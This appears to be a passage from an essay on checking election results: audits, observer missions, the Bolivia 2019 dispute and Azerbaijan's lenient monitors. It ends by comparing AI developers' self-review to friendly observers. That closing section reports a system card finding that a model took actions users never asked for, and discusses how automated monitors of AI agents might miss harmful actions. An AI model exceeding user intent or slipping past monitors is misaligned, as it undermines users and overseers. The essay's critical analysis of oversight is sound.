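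The letter also reduced the votes of well-connected candidates. In each province, the researchers identified the candidate with the closest ties to election officials, the government and President Hamid Karzai. These candidates averaged about 21 votes at a polling station without the letter and about 15 with it, a fall of roughly a quarter. Other candidates' votes barely changed, as one would expect if the lost votes were fraudulent. However, most estimates of the fall are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, so the evidence is weaker than for theft.

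Too many photographs were missing to settle the matter directly. Callen and Long obtained pictures of 20 per cent of the forms at centres with the letter and 15 per cent at the others. The letter may have led some managers to post forms that they would otherwise have held back, so the two sets of photographs are not comparable. Callen and Long therefore calculated the largest and smallest effects that were plausible given the missing forms. For candidates with a connection to the provincial counting office, the letter reduced altered votes per station by between 9 and 17. The larger figure is statistically significant, but the smaller one is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

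Fraud does not seem to have moved to nearby stations. The best-connected candidates also received fewer votes at stations within a kilometre of a centre that had the letter, perhaps because managers talked to one another. But candidates who were determined to win turned to other methods of cheating once this one became harder, according to a Slate report quoted in The American Prospect.

The exercise cost a little over $100,000, or about $200 per polling centre. Callen and Long compare this with the largest foreign observer mission, which spent about $10 million and reached around 85 centres. The comparison overstates the advantage of the photographs, because foreign observers also watch the voting, and a photograph of a tally sheet doesn't show how the ballots got into the box. The threat in the letter was also credible, because a separate complaints commission with UN backing could cancel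 votes. In that election it threw out about a quarter of the ballots and changed who held 30 seats. The same letter might have had less effect in a country where nobody would act on the photographs.

### Evidence-based elections

A tally sheet records what officials say is in the ballot box, and someone has to look at the ballots to check it. In 2012 the statistician Philip Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner proposed that election officials should have to provide evidence that the count is right. They argued that an election should "produce convincing evidence that it found the real winners" or else report that it cannot (quoted in Election Academy, 2012).

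*A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) sets out a three-part framework. First, the voting system has to leave a record that can be used to detect and correct software errors, which in practice means paper ballots. Second, a compliance audit checks that officials have kept the ballots safe and complete. Third, a risk-limiting audit compares a sample of the ballots with the announced result.

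Stark and Wagner wanted this to replace much of the official certification of voting machines. Certification costs so much that it keeps out new manufacturers, and Stark and Wagner warned that it could lead to regulatory capture by the existing ones. Certification also takes place before the election, so it cannot show whether the machines worked on the day.

Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, define a risk-limiting audit as any procedure that has a known minimum chance of correcting the reported outcome if that outcome is wrong. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, the chance is at least 95 per cent. The audit corrects an outcome by expanding to a full hand count, whose result replaces the reported one. Many US states instead check a fixed share of ballots or precincts, which generally gives no assurance of detecting or correcting a wrong outcome.

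### How many ballots are enough

Lindeman, Stark and Yates (2012), in *BRAVO*, set out a widely used method. Auditors draw paper ballots at random, read them by eye and keep a running score. Suppose that the announced result is 55 to 45. The score starts at 1. A ballot for the announced winner multiplies it by 1.1, which is the announced share of 0.55 divided by 0.5. A ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9, which is 0.45 divided by 0.5. The auditors accept the result once the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit of 0.05. After $n$ ballots, of which $k$ are for the announced winner with an announced share $p$, the rule is to stop if

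$$\frac{p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}}{(1/2)^{n}} \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the risk limit.

If the election was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to multiply the score by 1.1 or 0.9, so the score stays the same on average. A gambler who starts with one pound and plays a fair game has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty pounds. For the same reason, the auditors have at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a tied election, however long they continue. If the announced winner lost, the chance is even smaller.

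When the announced result is correct, the average number of ballots that the auditors need is about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2p)}{p\ln(2p) + (1-p)\ln(2(1-p))}$$

The top of the fraction measures how far the score has to climb, plus a little because the last ballot usually carries it past the target. The bottom is its average climb per ballot. For 55 to 45, this gives

$$\frac{2.996 + 0.048}{0.00501} \approx 610$$

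For 50.5 to 49.5, it gives

$$\frac{2.996 + 0.005}{0.0000500} \approx 60{,}000$$

*DiffSum* (2015) gives a simpler approximation, $2\ln(1/\alpha)/m^2$, where $m$ is the winner's lead as a fraction of the vote. The lead in the second election is a tenth as large as in the first, so the audit needs about a hundred times as many ballots.

The number of ballots an audit must examine depends partly on chance. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) calculates how widely that number varies when the risk limit is 10 per cent. For a 55–45 result, the average is 469 ballots, but half of all such audits would finish within 332 and one in ten would need more than 974. Real auditors draw ballots in batches instead of one at a time, which makes the original rule inefficient. Zagórski and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs about half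 as many ballots in the first batch.

Most large elections can be audited by checking relatively few ballots. Lindeman and colleagues found a median expected sample of 307 ballots across 255 statewide contests for US president between 1992 and 2008. In *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) suggest letting poll workers start the audit on election night by selecting each ballot with a 1 per cent chance. If the reported results of the 2016 presidential election were right, this method would have had at least a 99 per cent chance of confirming the outcome in 42 states without further sampling. In a very close or small race, auditors may as well count every ballot.

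A sample of 610 individual ballots can work as well as a sample of several hundred whole polling stations because each ballot comes from a different random place in the pile. But auditors have to go back to ballots that the authorities have usually held since election night, whereas observers can copy a tally sheet that night and keep the copy.

### Whether the paper can be trusted

The guarantee holds only if a full and accurate hand count of the paper would show who really won. Appel and Stark say that no procedure can limit the risk of a wrong result if the paper trail is untrustworthy. An audit could replace a correct result with a false one. If an official adds 50,000 forged ballots to the boxes before the audit, the auditors will count them with the rest. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023) adds that paper ballots are poor evidence if officials did not properly check who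 was entitled to vote.

Many US voters make their choices on a touchscreen machine that prints their ballot, and the printed ballot may be wrong before anyone counts it. Appel and Stark cite a study from Tennessee in which 47 per cent of voters did not look at the printout, and the rest looked at it for an average of about four seconds, though it listed 18 contests. In a separate experiment, researchers programmed machines to change one vote on each ballot, and only 7 per cent of voters noticed.

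If a hacked machine alters 5 per cent of the votes in a contest, and 7 per cent of the affected voters notice and ask for a new ballot, 4.65 per cent of the votes remain altered. About one voter in 285 complains, but none can prove that they did not press the wrong button, and no official would cancel an election on that evidence. An audit of the printed ballots would confirm the hacker's result. Appel and Stark therefore prefer ballots that voters mark by hand.

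A risk-limiting audit suits places where people trust the storage of ballots more than the counting. Officials in Colorado, which began routine statewide audits in 2017, can lock up the ballots and let others inspect the seals and records. In Russia, officials at many polling stations appear from the 2020 figures to have stuffed boxes or invented results, so an audit of the surviving ballots might only have confirmed a fraudulent outcome.

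### Bolivia, 2019

Outside reviewers make mistakes too. Evo Morales sought a fourth term in Bolivia's presidential election of 20 October 2019. A candidate could win in the first round with 40 per cent of the vote and a lead of ten points. That evening the electoral authorities stopped publishing their unofficial quick results. About 84 per cent of the count had been reported, and Morales led Carlos Mesa by just under eight points. When the authorities resumed publishing a day later, his lead was just over ten points. In the official count he won 47.08 per cent to Mesa's 36.51.

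Observers from the Organization of American States (OAS), a body of governments from across the Americas, said that the change in the trend was drastic and hard to explain. The Bolivian government agreed to let the OAS audit the election, and on 10 November the auditors announced that they could not validate the result. Morales promised a new election but resigned the same day, after weeks of protests and police mutinies, when the head of the armed forces suggested that he step down. In its final report in December, the OAS alleged intentional manipulation.

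The late shift was large. If Morales led by 7.9 points in the first 84 per cent of the count and by 10.6 overall, he must have won the remaining 16 per cent by about 25 points. But a late shift is suspicious only if the late votes should have resembled the early ones. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2020), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, found three faults in the OAS's statistics. The sudden jump in Morales's share near the end of the count came from an error by the OAS's analysts. Their comparison of early and late results within the same precinct did not account for the steady rise in his share throughout the count. And nearly the same patterns appeared in the previous election, which nobody had disputed. In a later version, Idrobo and colleagues found that most of the trend could be explained by an area's region and how rural it was. Morales was popular in the countryside,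 and results from there tended to come in late.

Other researchers continued to claim statistical evidence of fraud. The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover argued that Morales would have faced a second round if the late tally sheets had not favoured him so heavily. Rosnick (2022) replied that their methods detect fraud where none exists. Rosnick's study came from the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank with which Rodríguez is also affiliated, so the two sets of critics are not entirely separate.

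In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024), Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez responded to another article. One of that article's tests compared how two groups of results changed over time. This comparison is informative only if the groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, but they were already converging.

Mebane (2019) used a different method, a statistical model that estimates how many votes a party has stolen from its rivals or invented for people who stayed at home. The model attributed 22,519 fraudulent votes to Morales. If all of them were invented, removing them would leave his lead at about 10.2 points. If most were stolen from Mesa, the corrected lead could be below ten points, because each stolen vote adds one to Morales and takes one from Mesa. Mebane concluded that the fraudulent votes were not decisive.

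The OAS did not withdraw its conclusions. Gerardo de Icaza, its head of election observation, told The New York Times in 2020 that statistics neither prove nor disprove fraud, and that the auditors had found stronger evidence in falsified tally sheets and hidden computer systems. The academic who had done the analysis said the critics misrepresented his work, but he did not at first share his data and methods with them. After he released the data and methods, the Center for Economic and Policy Research reported that he had sorted the times on the tally sheets alphabetically instead of chronologically.

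De Icaza was right that the other findings have to be judged separately. The auditors reported that election data had passed through servers outside the official system, that officials had failed to protect election materials, some of which were burned, and that some tally sheets had forged signatures. They singled out 226 sheets because the same person appeared to have filled in the results for more than one polling station. Morales received about 91 per cent of the roughly 38,000 valid votes on those sheets.

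These findings are serious, but they do not establish that Morales's lead was under ten points. Undisclosed servers gave somebody the opportunity to alter data, but finding out whether anyone did requires comparing the published totals with the tally sheets. The 226 sheets could be genuine, since near-unanimous support for Morales was common in some rural areas and one literate person might have helped several stations with their paperwork. Even if every vote on those sheets were cancelled, Morales would still be a few hundredths of a point above the threshold. But if a few thousand of those votes were really cast for Mesa, there should have been a second round. Nobody can tell from the handwriting alone which of these happened.

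By the time Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez published their first analysis, Morales had been out of office for seven months.

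## Inviting observers who will approve

The Organization of American States could examine Bolivia's 2019 election only because the Bolivian government let it in. Foreign observers need the host's permission, so a government that plans to cheat could keep them out, but few do. As Hyde (2011) points out in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, Slobodan Milošević, Robert Mugabe and Vladimir Putin all sought reputable observers for their elections.

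### Why governments that cheat let observers in

In 1958 the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista asked the Organization of American States and the United Nations to watch his election. Both refused, saying they lacked the facilities. By 2006 foreign observers attended more than 80 per cent of the world's elections.

Hyde argues that governments began inviting observers to show that they were democratic, because democracies could expect more aid, investment and prestige. Other governments copied them to get the same benefits. Eventually so many invited observers that refusing them made a government look undemocratic. When Iran held its 2009 election without foreign observers, politicians and newspapers around the world took their absence as a sign that the government had stolen the election.

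A government that intends to cheat therefore has to compare two risks. Let $N$ be what it loses by keeping observers out, $C$ what it loses if they condemn the election, and $p$ the chance that they do. It does better to invite them when

$$pC < N$$

A single government can do little about $N$, but it can reduce $p$ and $C$. It can lower $p$ by inviting missions that rarely criticise anyone, or by limiting how many observers come and how long they stay. It can lower $C$ by setting a favourable report beside a critical one. After Belarus's 2010 election, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members include Russia, the United States and nearly all of Europe, found that the country had not met the organisation's standards. *Blaming the Refs* (Özkaraca and Pratt, 2026) reports that a mission from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group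 of former Soviet republics led by Russia, called the same election legitimate.

### Azerbaijan, 2013

Azerbaijan joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, in 2001. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly is made up of members of national parliaments, who also observe elections abroad. In Azerbaijan they worked alongside the OSCE's election office (ODIHR) and usually issued a joint statement with it.

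The most detailed account of these missions comes from the Independent Investigation Body (2018), which the Assembly set up to investigate alleged corruption among its members. The problems began in 2008, when several delegates rejected ODIHR's criticisms because they had seen nothing wrong in the polling stations. Their chairman, Andres Herkel, negotiated a compromise text and then told reporters that the election had been "a very good swimming exercise", but in an empty pool.

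ODIHR's mission for the presidential election of 9 October 2013 opened on 28 August. It had 13 core staff, 30 long-term observers and 280 more who came for the vote. A few members of the Assembly's delegation visited Baku for two days in September, and about thirty came from 7 to 10 October.

The day after the vote, the observers held two rival press conferences. ODIHR and a delegation from the OSCE's parliamentary assembly reported unequal conditions for candidates, allegations of intimidation, and significant problems at every stage of election day. Delegations from the Council of Europe and the European Parliament acknowledged restrictions on the press but praised the conduct of the vote. Robert Walter, the British MP who led the Council of Europe delegation, later reported that the official result, about 85 per cent for President Ilham Aliyev, reflected the will of the people.

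The two sides disagreed about what observers are for. Walter said his delegation was there to watch election day, and that other parts of the Council of Europe already followed the country between elections. He also objected that ODIHR had presumed the election would be flawed in a draft statement it showed him before the vote. Alain Destexhe, a Belgian member who was not on the 2013 mission, thought ODIHR's young graduates, using their checklists, would judge elections in France and Belgium undemocratic.

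Politicians can reasonably object to a verdict drafted before polling day, but observers can't tell from an orderly polling station who is missing from the ballot. According to the European Parliament delegation's own report, the authorities had imprisoned fourteen opposition politicians, journalists and activists in the months before the election.

The delegations also misread the figures for election day. ODIHR's observers found clear signs of ballot stuffing at 37 of the 1,151 polling stations where they watched the voting. Pino Arlacchi, who led the European Parliament delegation, dismissed this as 3.2 per cent of the stations observed and only 0.7 per cent of the country's 5,273. He could reach the smaller figure only by counting every unobserved station as clean. If the observed stations were typical, there was stuffing at about 170 nationwide. The true number was probably higher, because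 most observers stay at a station for only part of the day and officials are less likely to cheat in front of them. Arlacchi had a better point when he complained that ODIHR had not defined "bad or very bad", its rating of the count at 58 per cent of polling stations.

The Assembly's Bureau, its steering committee, adopted Walter's report by a very narrow majority. Andreas Gross, a delegate who had observed all but one of Azerbaijan's elections since 2000, told the Bureau that he had seen no progress. But Gerald Knaus of the European Stability Initiative, a Berlin think tank, told the investigators that of 41 observer missions in the country, only ODIHR's had found any particular problem.

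### Caviar, consultancy fees and the inquiry

Knaus's think tank had alleged in 2012 that Azerbaijan was using gifts and money to silence criticism in the Assembly, a practice that became known as "caviar diplomacy". The Assembly did not order an inquiry until January 2017, after Italian prosecutors had opened a case against one of its former members. It chose the three investigators itself, but two were former judges of the European Court of Human Rights and the third was a French investigating judge. Only the investigators could decide to keep any part of their report confidential.

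Their best-documented case concerned the Assembly's vote in January 2013 to reject a report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan by the German member Christoph Strässer. Luca Volontè, an Italian member, had worked against the report. Prosecutors suspected him of taking more than €2 million from Azerbaijani politicians, and the investigators traced payments to him through British shell companies. Six days after the vote, Volontè emailed one of those politicians, Elkhan Suleymanov, to ask whether Suleymanov had forgotten about him after the victory. Further payments followed. Volontè said on Italian television that the payments were for consultancy, under a ten-year contract worth €1 million a year. The investigators found substantial grounds to believe that the dealings were corrupt, but left a firm conclusion to the Italian courts.

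The investigators also believed a Ukrainian member who said that the head of the Azerbaijani state oil company's branch in Ukraine had offered him "any assistance needed" if he supported Pedro Agramunt for the leadership of the Assembly's centre-right group. Agramunt later became the Assembly's president. The gifts that gave the affair its name were mostly symbolic, and the investigators found no sign that they had secured anything in return.

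The findings on election observers were weaker. The investigators concluded that several members had breached the code of conduct through conflicts of interest, including Walter in 2013. Two Assembly staff members had said he should not have led the mission because his wife was Turkish and Turkey is Azerbaijan's closest ally. He replied that this was like telling a Frenchman to have no opinions about Wallonia. The investigators could not establish any other improper conduct on the missions. This does not clear the delegates, because the investigators depended heavily on witnesses' cooperation and never heard some of them, including Volontè. But nobody has shown that Azerbaijan paid for the praise of October 2013. Some delegates may simply have believed that a parliamentarian should encourage a young democracy rather than scold it.

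The Assembly punished its own members first. Agence Europe's *First sanctions in complaints of corruption in parliamentary assembly* reports that the Assembly's rules committee sanctioned four sitting members, including Agramunt, on 15 May 2018. They lost most of their rights as members but kept their votes, according to JAMnews' *Head of Azerbaijani delegation to PACE comes under sanctions*. In June the committee banned fourteen former members from the Council of Europe's buildings for life. The committee's chair, Petra De Sutter, said they could still ask to enter as ordinary visitors, according to Agence Europe's *As part of Azerigate, 14 former PACE members have access to Council*.

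Eduard Lintner, a German politician who left the Assembly in 2010, became a lobbyist for Azerbaijan. The investigative journalism network OCCRP reports in *Eduard Lintner* (2017) that three companies paid him €819,500 between 2012 and 2014. In July 2025 a Munich court convicted him of bribing elected officials and gave him a suspended nine-month sentence and a €10,000 fine, which he appealed, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In January 2026 the same court convicted Axel Fischer, a former German member of the Assembly, of taking bribes. It counted only the €24,500 in cash he received from autumn 2014, because the law did not cover another €79,000 in earlier payments, according to JAMnews' *Ex-German MP convicted of taking bribes from Azerbaijan receives suspended sentence*. Fischer denied taking any money, and his lawyers said he would appeal.

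The investigators recommended that when ODIHR decides for good reason not to send a mission, the Assembly should normally not send observers either. In 2015, ODIHR cancelled its mission to Azerbaijan because the country wanted to admit far fewer observers than ODIHR thought it needed, but the Assembly sent a delegation anyway. The recommendation would stop a host from replacing a strict observer with a lenient one. It would also leave the Assembly's members less free to disagree when they think ODIHR is wrong.

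### Friendly missions

Private groups also observed Azerbaijan's elections. One of them, the European Academy for Elections Observation, observed the 2013 vote. It was run by Stef Goris, a Belgian former member of the Assembly. A press article cited by the Independent Investigation Body quoted him as acknowledging that one of Lintner's organisations had paid for the flights and hotels. Goris told the investigators that his group had received no payment. Stefanie Schiffer, who represented a network of independent election monitors, told them that several governments repressed local observer groups, bought missions from established democracies and set up compliant organisations of their own.

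Political scientists call such missions "zombie" or low-quality monitors, meaning observers who are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Özkaraca and Pratt take the term from Bush, Cottiero and Prather, and cite their finding that by 2020 zombies were observing about as many elections as high-quality missions. Outside the long-established democracies, the share of national elections with at least one low-quality mission rose from about 23 per cent in 2000 to 39 per cent in 2020.

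Nobody can observe willingness directly, so these figures are based on whether an organisation has signed the 2005 Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation, which commits observers to open and systematic methods. Of the 141 organisations that sent observers between 2000 and 2020, 107 had not signed. By a different test, an organisation fails if more than half of its final reports are missing or shorter than three pages, and 113 of the 141 fail. Reports by high-quality missions average 43 pages.

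Both tests misclassify some groups. An honest group that observes a single election may never have heard of the Declaration, and dishonest groups can sign it. The Council of Europe's Assembly and the European Parliament had both signed it, so the first test would not have classified either as a zombie in 2013. The count therefore misses cases in which a respectable institution sends a friendly delegation.

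A friendly mission is not reliable evidence that the host means to cheat, because some governments probably invite these observers to please an ally or a regional organisation. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted low-quality observers from its regional organisation. Ties to Russia, which has sponsored many such groups, predict their presence more consistently than a country's level of democracy does. Other things being equal, a country that sends no exports to Russia has about a 42 per cent chance of hosting such a group at an election, compared with 60 per cent for a country that sends a quarter of its exports there.

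### Do friendly verdicts persuade anyone?

In 2017 the political scientists Debre and Morgenbesser argued that friendly missions can help autocrats because they copy the look of professional ones. Friendly missions have official-sounding names and are led by retired statesmen, and most voters cannot check their record. Voters may also prefer observers from nearer home. Bush and Prather found that in Tunisia, observers from the Arab League, many of whose members are autocracies, raised people's confidence in an election more than observers from the European Union or the United States did.

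Özkaraca and Pratt tested what happens when a friendly report contradicts a critical one. Early in 2026 they asked about 1,000 Kenyans to imagine a disputed presidential election in 2032. One group read only that the president had won and the opposition had objected, and rated the election's integrity 5.1 out of 10 on average. A second group also read that the European Union or the African Union had found the election neither free nor fair, which lowered the average rating by nearly two points. A third group read all of this and also that the East African Community, a regional body with a weak record as an observer, had called the election free and fair. Their average rating was no higher than the second group's. The friendly report made strong supporters of the president more confident in the result and his opponents less confident, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

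About 200 current and former US foreign policy officials took part in a simulated White House meeting on a similar crisis. Here the friendly report did restore some confidence in the election. A direct attack on the critical observers also restored some confidence, but unlike the friendly report, it provoked a backlash in the officials' policy preferences toward Kenya.

The professionals were no harder to fool than voters, perhaps because they worry more about punishing an ally on disputed evidence. If so, the government only needs to create doubt. However, the election was imaginary, and Özkaraca and Pratt recruited the officials through LinkedIn, so the size of the effect in a real crisis is unknown. Work on real elections has found similar effects. *Competing Verdicts*, by Morrison, Savun and colleagues, finds that conflicting reports make people less sure whether there was misconduct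 and less sure that observers are reliable at all.

### Real observers in Armenia and Moscow

Governments would have little reason to avoid strict observers if observers made no difference to the count. Hyde tested whether they do in a 2007 article on Armenia's presidential election of February 2003. OSCE staff had given each team of observers a list of polling stations to visit, and drew up the lists without regard to how the stations were likely to vote. The assignment was therefore close to random, although nobody had planned an experiment. In the first round, President Robert Kocharian averaged about 54 per cent of the vote at stations that observers did not visit and about 48 per cent at those they did.

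The six-point gap mattered because Kocharian finished on 49.5 per cent, just short of the 50 per cent he needed to avoid a second round. Without observers he might have passed it. In the second round the gap was only about two points. Hyde's comparison depends on the lists having been as good as random. If the OSCE's staff had favoured stations that were easy to reach by road, and voters there liked Kocharian less, fraud would not explain the whole gap.

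Enikolopov and co-authors studied Russia's parliamentary election of December 2011 with a volunteer group, Citizen Observer, which sent trained observers to 156 randomly chosen polling stations out of Moscow's 3,164. The ruling party, United Russia, received about 36 per cent of the vote at those stations and about 47 per cent at the others.

Eleven points is probably an underestimate of the fraud, since officials could still cheat without the observer noticing or throw the observer out. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov found that United Russia's share in the same election rose steeply with turnout across Moscow. The experiment supports a similar conclusion without assuming how honest votes should be distributed.

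### Where the fraud goes

Officials who cannot cheat at one polling station may cheat at the next. That would not only reduce the benefit of observers but also exaggerate it in studies like these, because the stations used for comparison would become more fraudulent. Suppose that observers cover a fraction $f$ of equally large stations and prevent fraud worth $d$ points at each, and that officials move all of it to the others. The measured gap is then

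$$d + \frac{f}{1-f}\,d = \frac{d}{1-f}$$

In Moscow $f$ was about 0.05, so even if officials had moved every vote, the observers would still have prevented about 10.5 of the 11 points at the stations they watched. In Armenia the OSCE's observers covered a much larger share of stations, so the same assumption would matter much more there. If they had covered half, the true effect would be three points instead of six.

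Experiments designed to detect such movement have had conflicting results. In Ghana in 2008, Ichino and Schündeln sent observers to randomly chosen voter registration centres. The rolls grew about a sixth less in areas with observers, but some of the suspect registrations seemed to have moved to nearby areas. In Afghanistan, Callen and Long found less fraud at polling centres near those that had received their warning letter.

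Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argued in 2012 that moving fraud to an earlier stage may do more harm. A government afraid to stuff ballot boxes can spend the year before the election taking over television stations and appointing loyal judges, and those changes last long after the vote. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?*, a study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007 found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law. It gives Armenia as an example. After the OSCE condemned the 2003 elections, Kocharian's government relied on biased media coverage and on pressing state employees to campaign for it. The observers gave the 2007 parliamentary election a passing grade.

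Strict observers tend to go where they expect trouble, so the rule of law may have been about to decline in those countries whether they came or not. Nobody can assign observers to whole countries at random, so doubt about the cause will probably remain. The Armenian example is also more an argument against missions that look mainly at polling day than against observers in general. ODIHR's long-term observers in Azerbaijan reported on the press and on pressure against candidates, the part of the election that Walter wanted to leave to others.

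### Telling a credible mission from a friendly one

When two missions contradict each other, readers can usually learn something from who paid for each. A host that pays for observers' flights and hotels can decline to invite the same people next time. The OSCE's member governments fund ODIHR. Azerbaijan is one of them, but it does not choose the head of the mission that examines it.

How long observers stay limits what they can honestly claim. Schiffer told the inquiry that under the Declaration of Principles a small mission should disclose who its members are, how long it stayed and how many people it met, and should not pass judgement on the election as a whole. A parliamentarian who spends three days in a country can report that a dozen polling stations were calm, but cannot say from those visits whether the campaign was fair.

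A published method lets others find mistakes, as they did with the Organization of American States' statistics in Bolivia. It also helps to separate amateurs from shams. In *"Zombie" election monitors*, an ACE Project discussion among election practitioners, one contributor suggested pressing weak but established organisations to adopt international standards and sign the Declaration, and reserved the word "zombie" for less established groups formed only to discredit elections. Another pointed out that even well-known missions sometimes give their report to the government and never publicise it, especially when it is unflattering.

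The most useful evidence is how often a mission has criticised bad elections. Suppose a reader thinks fraud is as likely as not, and the mission never criticises an honest election. If it catches nine frauds in ten, its approval should lower the reader's estimate of the chance of fraud from 50 per cent to about 9. If it catches half of them, the estimate should fall to about 33 per cent. If it has never criticised anyone, its approval should not change the estimate, and neither should the approval of forty more missions like it. Criticism from a mission that condemns every election is equally uninformative. ODIHR's critics in the Assembly accused it of doing this in eastern Europe, and they could have tested the charge by comparing its verdicts across countries.

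## How AI developers review themselves

A frontier AI developer can carry out most of a review with its own staff, whereas a government that wants a lenient election observer mission has to find an outside group to provide one. The developer decides which dangers matter, tests its model for them and judges the results, much as the majority in the House of Commons once ruled on election petitions.

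Developers base these reviews on a safety framework, a published policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. Its policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with stricter safeguards than the one below. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger the company tracks.

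### Who could overrule the company

A developer takes five decisions on the way to releasing a model:

1. It writes the framework. Executives draft the thresholds and the board approves them. Since January 2026 a California law has required large developers to publish their frameworks, follow them and justify any material change within 30 days. The state can fine a company for breaking its framework but cannot stop it from weakening one.
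2. It tests the model. Outside evaluators and government institutes can run their own tests before release only if the company gives them access.
3. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic the decision has belonged to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". In both companies the board could reverse it.
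4. It publishes a report. California requires a summary of the risk assessment, but the company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety.
5. It approves the release. A committee of OpenAI's board can halt one. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, though usually only after people have started using it.

OpenAI made all these decisions for GPT-5.6, a family of three models it released in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. It found that none reached Critical in cybersecurity or High in self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the flagship model and estimated that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07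 per cent. It concluded that the model still met its safety bar, which seems reasonable for so small a change, although OpenAI had also set that bar.

The same document also contains unflattering findings. For example, GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what the user intended, such as by taking actions nobody had asked for.

### A threshold without a good test

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, but no standard test shows when a model reaches it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). The review objects that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys, and that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility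 that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate it fully. The 16 employees worked for the company under review, though they probably knew Claude's strengths as a research assistant better than any outsider did.

METR disagreed with Anthropic again over the company's next risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Such a threshold is of little use unless the company acts when it may plausibly have been crossed. Anthropic had acted this way on biological weapons risks in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

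### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

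The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system would qualify whether it finishes a tenth of such tasks or nine-tenths. It also sets no limit on how much people can intervene when a system works "under human direction". Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 40 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67 per cent, but the true rate could be from 40 to 80 per cent.

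Most of the other evidence concerned how heavily researchers used agents. By mid-August the research staff were getting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. OpenAI warned that research would probably not speed up as much as these figures had risen. It added that its researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power.

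A company that is raising money benefits from hitting a public target on time, so OpenAI had an interest in rating its progress towards an automated intern highly. Its safety framework gives it the opposite interest, because a High rating for self-improvement brings extra obligations. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 was below High, and two months later it said that it had an automated intern. Both statements may be true. The 2025 framework sets High at roughly the point where every researcher has the equivalent of a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is more than an intern, and by September OpenAI also had a newer model. But OpenAI set both thresholds, and it benefits whenever a system meets the intern target but stays below High.

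### Claude's rating of Claude

Eleven days later Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "leads" at AL4, where it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint puts the share at under 1 per cent in February, while The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, which carries a Reuters report, puts it at 1 per cent in March.

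Using somebody else's scale was an improvement on writing the definition in-house. But Anthropic had its own models read Slack messages and other work records and assign the ratings, as it disclosed. A generous rater would inflate the result. Let $q$ be the true share of work at AL4, and suppose that the rater recognises all of it but also puts a fraction $e$ of the other work there by mistake. The index then shows

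$$q + (1-q)\,e$$

If $e$ is 10 per cent, a reading of 26 per cent means that the true share is about 18 per cent. But the same error would have produced a reading of at least 10 per cent in February, when the index showed less than 1 per cent. Bias could therefore explain the rise only if it grew, which might have happened if much more of the work in August lay close to the boundary of AL4, or if a different model did the rating. Outsiders could settle this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor metrics like this one.

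Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These rates don't show whether the monitors catch nearly every harmful action or only the obvious ones. To find out, someone has to plant harmful actions and count how many get through.

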